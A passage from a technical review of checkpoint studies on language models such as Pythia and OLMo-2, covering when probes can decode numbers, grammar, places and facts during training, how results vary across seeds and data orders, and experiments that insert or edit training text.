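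Other interventions show that the model uses this part of its activity when it adds. At 210 billion tokens, replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of a wrong number cut accuracy from 49% to 2%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Moving the coordinates to their ideal positions without further training never raised accuracy by more than 2 points. The helix also has to suit the operation. When a model trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, the helix helped with the first two but lowered multiplication accuracy by 11 to 12 points at the earlier checkpoints.

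Months gave a similar result to numbers. Pulling the months' representations towards a circle, the shape that word statistics alone can produce, raised accuracy on held-out month problems by 21.6 points at 210 billion training tokens. At 42 billion, it made almost no difference and accuracy stayed close to its minimum, although the months' positions could already be decoded.

For places, the experiment can't separate the effect of improving the geometry from the effect of supplying the answers, because the coordinates of three cities already determine which two are closest. In arithmetic, by contrast, the helix gives the positions of 47 and 38 but not their sum. At 42 billion tokens, a pull towards the right coordinates raised accuracy on landmarks by 11.9 points, but it may just have taught the model where the landmarks are. A better test would use a task that depends on location but whose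 answer isn't determined by the coordinates alone.

Entities in a prompt are even harder to test this way, because the box that holds a key changes from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed position to pull the key towards. A comparable experiment would have to act on binding vectors, and nobody appears to have tried this during training.

### Subject and verb in Pythia-6.9B

The clearest case of decodable information that a model doesn't yet express comes from grammar, which serves here only as a comparison because it concerns no place, date or entity. He et al. gave Pythia prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". They also trained a probe on the model's final vector to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. Guessing scores 0.50 on both the preference test and the probe's task.

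| Choice (Pythia-6.9B) | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are", simple phrases | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Singular or plural verb, varied phrases | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

For subjects and verbs, the probe was close to its maximum score by step 512, about 1.1 billion tokens, while the model's output was still at chance. The probe scored low at step 0, so the model acquired most of this information in training. But the output had improved by step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, so the delay was at most about a billion tokens and possibly far less. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improved together.

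He and colleagues explain the delay through the readout, the vectors that score each token. The model prefers "are" when

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) > 0,$$

where $h$ is the final vector and $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the readout vectors for the two words.

Suppose $h$ is $(2, 1)$ after a plural subject and $(2, -1)$ after a singular one. A probe can recover the subject's number perfectly from the second entry. If $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is $(-0.5, 0)$, its dot product with $h$ is $-1$ in both cases, so the model always answers "is" and scores 50%. If training changes the difference to $(-0.1, 0.5)$ and leaves both values of $h$ the same, the dot products become $0.3$ and $-0.7$, and the model answers correctly in both cases.

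The final vectors also have to change. When He and colleagues decoded the step-512 vectors for the simple phrases with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, even the best readout scored only 0.49. A slow readout therefore can't fully explain subject-verb agreement.

The evidence for a slow readout is stronger when the task is predicting ordinary text. Decoding Pythia-1B's step-512 vectors with the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 0.15 nats on Wikipedia articles in nine languages, but by only 0.06 nats for English, the language of nearly all of Pythia's training text. As described earlier, raising the readout's learning rate in small models also made their outputs catch up sooner, but the probe in that experiment predicted how common the next token is, which is much simpler than grammar.

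The closest comparison for facts about entities is the binding study on Pythia-1.4B, which detected no difference between when the probe began to improve and when the output did.

### Labels the model never had

The agreement probe was trained on subjects labeled singular or plural, whereas the model has to learn agreement from ordinary text along with everything else. With two possible answers, fitting a probe is much like retraining the difference between their readout vectors, plus a constant, for this task alone. The gap between the probe and the model therefore shows how much better the model's answers could be with a readout trained for the task.

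A probe can also learn the knowledge being tested from its labels. He et al. asked models which of two numbers is greater, and a probe on Pythia-6.9B scored 0.86 before the model was trained. The probe had probably learned a value for each number from the labels, since every number appeared in many pairs. At the end of the model's training, the probe scored 1.00 and the model scored 0.63. He et al. therefore don't treat the probe's score as evidence that the model encodes the comparison. Similarly, a coordinate probe that learns a latitude for each country from its labels would make the map seem to form earlier than it does.

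Probing can also date a representation later than it actually formed. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that when a model stores many properties in overlapping directions, a linear probe may miss one that the model encodes linearly.

A direction that a probe reads almost perfectly may still be of little use for changing the model's answer. Xun pushed the activity of six Pythia models along their probes' directions at eight checkpoints each. In 43 of the 48 cases, the effect was indistinguishable from that of a random push. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the push moved the answer the wrong way, but about two of the 48 cases would pass Xun's threshold by chance.

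Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects the output. But pushing activations along the directions where the information was readable didn't reliably change the output even at the last checkpoint, so the results don't show when the information began to affect it. The models' answers improved during training, so the models may have used other directions. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, and a repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave only weak support.

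A fairer test of a delay would give the model labels as well. Hong and colleagues in effect did this for arithmetic. They trained the 9-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B on 7,000 labelled additions, without encouraging it to form a helix, and it eventually reached about 95% accuracy on new additions. Without this extra training, the model needed at least 84 billion tokens of ordinary training to reach half its final accuracy at stepping through numbers. The two tasks differ, but much of the delay may reflect how little arithmetic training ordinary text provides.

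## What one training run on fixed data cannot show

In checkpoint studies, most estimates of when a representation appears come from one training run per model. Suppose a probe for the positions of cities passes its threshold after 20 billion tokens in one run of OLMo-2 7B. To conclude that models trained on similar text learn where cities are after about 20 billion tokens, we have to assume that several features of that run had little effect on the timing.

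| Feature of the run | What the general conclusion assumes | Public runs that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Other random weights would give about the same date | Ten runs at each of five small Pythia sizes |
| Data order | The same text in another sequence would give about the same date | The same small Pythia runs; three mid-training runs of OLMo-2 1B |
| Corpus | Similar text describes cities about as often and in as many ways | Pythia on the standard and the deduplicated Pile |
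| Learning rate | The date depends on the text and not on the schedule | Apparently none that change only this |
| Architecture and size | Other transformers learn at a similar pace | Pythia's eight sizes, which also differ in learning rate |

### Causes that move together

After $t$ steps of $B$ tokens each, a model has trained on $D = Bt$ tokens. If the text is in random order and mentions a fact $r$ times per token on average, the model has trained on about $n = rD$ mentions of it. The learning rate is also a fixed function of $t$. Within one run, the step number determines the token count, the number of mentions, and the learning rate, so a curve of probe accuracy can't show which of them matters.

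Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, for example, a Pythia model trains on another 84 billion tokens, the cumulative count of "Nairobi" roughly doubles, the learning rate falls, and new kinds of sentences about Nairobi appear in the training text. If Nairobi's position becomes easier to decode in that interval, any of these changes could be the cause.

The learning rate is a serious alternative explanation for why representations appear early in training. In Pythia, it rises to its peak by about step 2,000, a phase called warm-up, and then declines. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that benchmark scores start to rise above chance around step 1,000 and that representations change fastest around step 2,000. They also note that other researchers found that several of Pythia's attention circuits form between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, or roughly steps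 1,000 to 5,000. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the effective number of dimensions in the last layer's activity fell sharply during warm-up, then rose, then fell again in both Pythia and OLMo-2.

The first few billion tokens of text and the rising learning rate could each explain this timing. Training another model with a warm-up twice as long would help to distinguish them, because the timing should shift if it depends on the warm-up but stay mostly the same if it depends on the text.

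Data order probably matters less for well-known facts, at least through its effect on counts. If a representation forms once a fact has appeared $c$ times, and mentions arrive independently at random, the number of tokens needed varies between data orders with a relative standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} .$$

The variation is 3% for 1,000 mentions and 33% for nine. Real mentions cluster, since an article about Nairobi names the city many times. If each document contains ten mentions, 1,000 mentions come from only 100 documents, and the variation rises to 10%.

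### What Pythia's shared data order allows

Pythia's shared data order makes the suite useful for comparing model sizes, but it also means the eight models are not independent repetitions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. If all eight change at step 3,000, the cause could be something in the batches just before that step or the shared timing of the learning-rate schedule.

OLMo-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B are close in size but differ in corpus, tokens per step, learning-rate schedule, length of training and arrangement of layers, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. A result found in both models holds despite these differences. If the models give different results, nobody can tell from these models alone which difference is responsible.

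The two versions of Pythia come closer to a controlled test of the corpus's effect, since they have the same model sizes and training recipe. But removing near-duplicates from the Pile also changed the data order, and because the deduplicated Pile is smaller, its models trained on about half of the text twice.

### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 more Pythia models to measure how much a run depends on chance. They added nine seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the existing run at each size, there are now 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. All use the standard Pile and the same settings.

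Each new seed changes both the starting weights and how the training data is arranged. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length passages, so a new seed changes which documents share a passage as well as the order of the passages.

Apart from two outliers, runs with the same model size had similar accuracy throughout training. The researchers also fitted probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a location. In most cases the probes improved from about step 1,000 and levelled off near step 10,000, with little variation between seeds.

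Individual answers were much less stable. To compare runs, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, kappa stayed near 0.5. With four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions. Kappa was higher at step 1,000, about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answer.

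A similar pattern is likely for places. The average score over thousands of cities could rise at nearly the same training step in every run, while the step at which a probe first locates Nairobi correctly varies a good deal. Estimates of when a model learns something are therefore more reliable for whole datasets than for single facts.

The two outliers are seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their training loss jumped suddenly, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), by a different group, found the same outliers by comparing next-token predictions. The two models' predictions were far from those of the other seeds, and the study excluded both models from its averages. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*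 (2025) uses seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so its five models at this size include one outlier, seed 3.

Two of the 50 runs are outliers, and both are among the ten runs of the largest size. Two in ten is compatible with a true outlier rate at that size of anywhere from 3% to 56%, and no comparable set of seeds exists for larger Pythia models.

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured timing directly. They fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states by properties of the weights, such as their size and spread. The table gives the average step at which runs moved from one state to the next, and how much that step varied between seeds.

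| Size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

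For models of up to 160 million parameters, one run would have given a good estimate of when the changes typically occur. At 410 million, even without the outliers, the timing of the first change varies by 22,600 steps (about 47 billion tokens), which is more than the average number of steps before it occurs. These are changes in the weights, not in any decodable fact, so timings measured with a probe might vary less. But timing is least consistent at the largest size tested, so the single runs of still larger models call for caution.

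The researchers also report that their measures followed very similar paths at different model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for probe scores. This is weaker evidence of similar timing than it seems, because they computed the correlation over all tasks and checkpoints together, and curves that rise early and then level off correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later.

A few runs separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data. In an appendix, van der Wal and colleagues list three extra runs with 160 million parameters that change only the data seed and three that change only the weights. A researcher could find when a representation appears in each run and compare the spread within the two sets. The comparison would be rough, because each set has only four runs even with the original included. If those times are normally distributed, the 95% confidence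 interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

All of these runs use models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the smallest size at which Ravulapalli and Chadha could reliably decode a six-way binding. The runs therefore can't show whether binding emerges at a consistent point in training. They are more useful for studying maps, since coordinate probes already work to some extent on small Pythia models.

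### The order of skills in different model families

Models might learn tasks in the same order even if they learn them at different points in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with their 91 small tasks on Pythia, OLMo and two 7-billion-parameter models from LLM360, another project that publishes training checkpoints. LLM360 trained one model, Amber, mainly on ordinary language and the other, Crystal, on a mixture with much more code. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

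| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 7B and Crystal | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 |
| Amber and Crystal | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M | 0.64 |

Model size seems to matter at least as much as model family. The four 7B models have an average correlation of 0.89 with one another, despite their different training data. Pairs of different sizes within OLMo-2 or within Pythia average 0.82.

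Part of this agreement may come from tasks that models never learn, which Liu and colleagues rank as tied for last. If two models failed to learn the same 40 tasks out of 100 and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.77. The real share of unlearned tasks may be smaller, but most combinations that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would be a better test of learning order.

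The agreement was much weaker without a fixed threshold. The average correlation was 0.86 when the threshold was 50% accuracy but 0.53 when it was half of each model's best score, and only 0.09 for one pair. Liu and colleagues argue that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task.

They also expected combined tasks, such as translating a word and then capitalising it, to appear no earlier than their parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both.

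These results support comparing models by the order in which they learn things rather than by when they learn them, but the tasks on capitals and currencies can't show whether different models learn countries before cities, or places before dates.

### Opposite trends in OLMo-3 and Apertus

Two models can improve at the same tasks while a measure of their internal activity rises in one and falls in the other. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, compared seven checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B with eleven of Apertus 8B, which also has public checkpoints. They used exam questions from five subjects that mostly test knowledge, such as anatomy and world history, and five that mostly test reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic.

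They measured how far apart the two groups of questions are in the model's activity:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_K - \mu_R \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_K + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_R} .$$

Here $\mu_K$ and $\mu_R$ are the average vectors for knowledge and reasoning questions, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. For the first and last checkpoints, the table gives accuracy and the average of $R$ over the layers. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

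| Model | Accuracy, knowledge | Accuracy, reasoning | Separation $R$, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.283 to 0.585 | 0.279 to 0.460 | 0.275 to 0.156 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.260 to 0.621 | 0.254 to 0.433 | 0.252 to 0.323 |

A researcher with only the OLMo-3 checkpoints might have concluded that knowledge and reasoning become less distinct as a model improves, but the Apertus checkpoints would have suggested the opposite.

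The reason for the difference is unclear. The OLMo-3 checkpoints include midtraining and the long-document stage, while the Apertus checkpoints come only from pretraining. Neither curve is steady. The trend also depends on the measure, since in OLMo-3 the separation between the two groups fell while a linear probe for them became slightly more accurate (0.814 to 0.849).

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad repeated each measurement on three sets of questions, so their error bars show how much the results depend on the choice of questions, but not how much a second training run would differ. The researchers say that one run of each model can't support general conclusions about training. The same limit applies to any checkpoint study that resamples its cities or prompts but has only one training run.

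### Inserting facts at chosen points

A researcher can separate the number of mentions from the stage of training by choosing when the mentions happen. Chang, Park and colleagues did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), using checkpoints of the first OLMo after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and resumed training with these passages in some of the batches. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with repeated mentions 100 steps apart.

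The probability of the invented fact jumped after each mention, then gradually fell. The immediate gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger at late checkpoints than at early ones. This supports the idea that a mention has about the same effect whenever it occurs in training.

When the model had seen a passage ten times in the same words, it forgot the passage more slowly at 1.5 trillion tokens than at the two earlier checkpoints. The learning rate was also lower by then, so these results alone could not show whether longer training improves a model's memory. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the late checkpoint's advantage disappeared. Ordinary checkpoints could not have shown this, because the late ones always have a low learning rate.

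The decay also suggests that a model can't learn a fact whose mentions are too far apart, however many there are. Chang and colleagues propose a longest useful gap between mentions, which they call the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extrapolating forgetting curves, so it remains a hypothesis. Suppose a fact appears once every 10 billion tokens. If a model only needs 100 mentions, it will learn the fact after 1 trillion tokens, but if each gain fades completely within 5 billion tokens, it never will. A checkpoint that hasn't yet learned the fact is compatible with both accounts.

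With batches one sixteenth as large, each mention had a bigger effect, but that effect faded faster. Pythia and OLMo were trained with different batch sizes, which is another reason not to attribute a difference between them to their training text.

These experiments show whether the effect of a mention depends on the stage of training, but Chang and colleagues gave up some realism to isolate that effect. Almost nothing else in the corpus bears on an invented Martian government, whereas thousands of passages about Kenya, coffee or long-distance running contain indirect information about Nairobi. The ten mentions also came within about 4 billion tokens, with none afterwards. The researchers measured the probability of a phrase, not whether a probe could recover the fact.

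Others have since used the method on OLMo-2. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model further, placing prerequisite knowledge at the start, middle or end. It found that adding related background knowledge helped about as much as adding paraphrases of the facts. The ordering experiment used a model that had already finished pretraining, and order may have a different effect on a model that is still forming its first representations.

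### Editing the original training text

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) worked with real facts. They took early OLMo-2 checkpoints, edited the next training batches and retrained on them. The edited stretch lasted 500 steps (roughly 1 billion tokens) for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 steps (roughly 0.6 billion tokens) for the 7-billion-parameter model. They tested facts, such as the capital of a country, that the model had first learned at the end of that stretch.

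When the researchers replaced every document that mentions both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentions either half stopped the model from learning the facts at all. Moving documents that mention both halves to an earlier batch made the model learn some facts sooner.

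The edits show that co-occurrences help cause learning, which a correlation between counts and accuracy can't establish. Co-occurrences in the latest batches aren't the whole cause, though. The model had already trained on earlier ones, and other documents may connect the two names indirectly. The stronger edit is harder to interpret because it replaced 17% to 44% of all documents, while the weaker one replaced at most 5%. But accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the edits did not simply damage the model.

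Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated training from the same weights, on the same batches in the same order. After the repeat, the model correctly answered only 78% to 90% of the multiple-choice questions it had just learned to answer in the original run. They attribute the difference to small numerical variations when many processors share the work. Some of the original answers were probably lucky too, since the model had only just gone from wrong to right on these questions. It is therefore uncertain when a model learns a particular fact, even with a fixed seed.

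This design is more realistic than inserting invented facts, because the text and the facts are real. But it takes more compute, and so far it has been used only on short stretches near the start of training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in one training run instead of training a model for each. They trained OLMo-2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. In one experiment, they tested the model's knowledge of some invented facts every 1,000 steps and used the results to adjust how often those facts appeared in the next part of training. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them.

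Bordt and Pawelczyk's method shows how many mentions it takes to keep a model's knowledge on a planned course. It can't show how mentions at a fixed frequency would affect that knowledge, because the frequency depends on the model's progress. One experiment could also influence another. They tested for this by training existing checkpoints further on different combinations of the changes, and found negligible effects.

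*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is the most closely controlled of these studies. It repeats the mid-training stage of OLMo-2 1B from Ai2's own starting point, with the same data order, but adds one document from each of a set of matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Any consistent difference between the inserted and omitted documents must come from training on the inserted ones. The study tests whether an observer can tell that a document was in the training text, but researchers could use the same design to insert descriptions of invented towns and test whether a coordinate probe places the towns correctly.

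The study's comparison model comes from one of three mid-training runs that Ai2 released, each with a different data order. These models are large enough for binding to be decodable, unlike the small Pythia models with extra seeds. A researcher could compare the three runs to test whether data order affects binding, but only over the last 50 billion tokens, after most of the learning has happened in the first stage.

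### Varying the data in small models

Researchers who want to change the whole training text usually have to use small models, as Chan and colleagues did when they balanced the frequencies of country names. In an ordinary run, a model sees more diverse examples as it trains on more tokens, so the effects of diversity and token count are hard to separate. To vary diversity, Li and Webb kept the number of different training prompts at 2 million and changed only how many words those prompts drew on.

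They then repeated their test of swapping the network's internal markers of the patterns. With 50 words, the swap never changed the answer in the expected way. With 100 words it did so 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it nearly always did. At 100 words, using ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%, though the ten patterns were also longer, which may have contributed.

The results for binding were similar but less extreme. The networks read two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and had to give the property of one person. When any word could serve as a name or a property, swapping the binding vectors changed the answer every time. When each word had a fixed role, the swap changed the answer 44% of the time. With a vocabulary of only five words, the figure was 23%. A simpler network without attention also learned to bind in this way, so the result doesn't seem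 to depend on the transformer architecture.

Li and Webb repeated their runs with three to five seeds, which would be too expensive for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their experiments show whether variety alone can determine which mechanism a network learns. But the binding prompts are only five tokens long, the words have no meaning, and the networks learn nothing else. In a natural corpus, adding new names also changes how often each name appears and what the text says about it, so we can't predict from these experiments how much variety Pythia or OLMo needed before binding formed.
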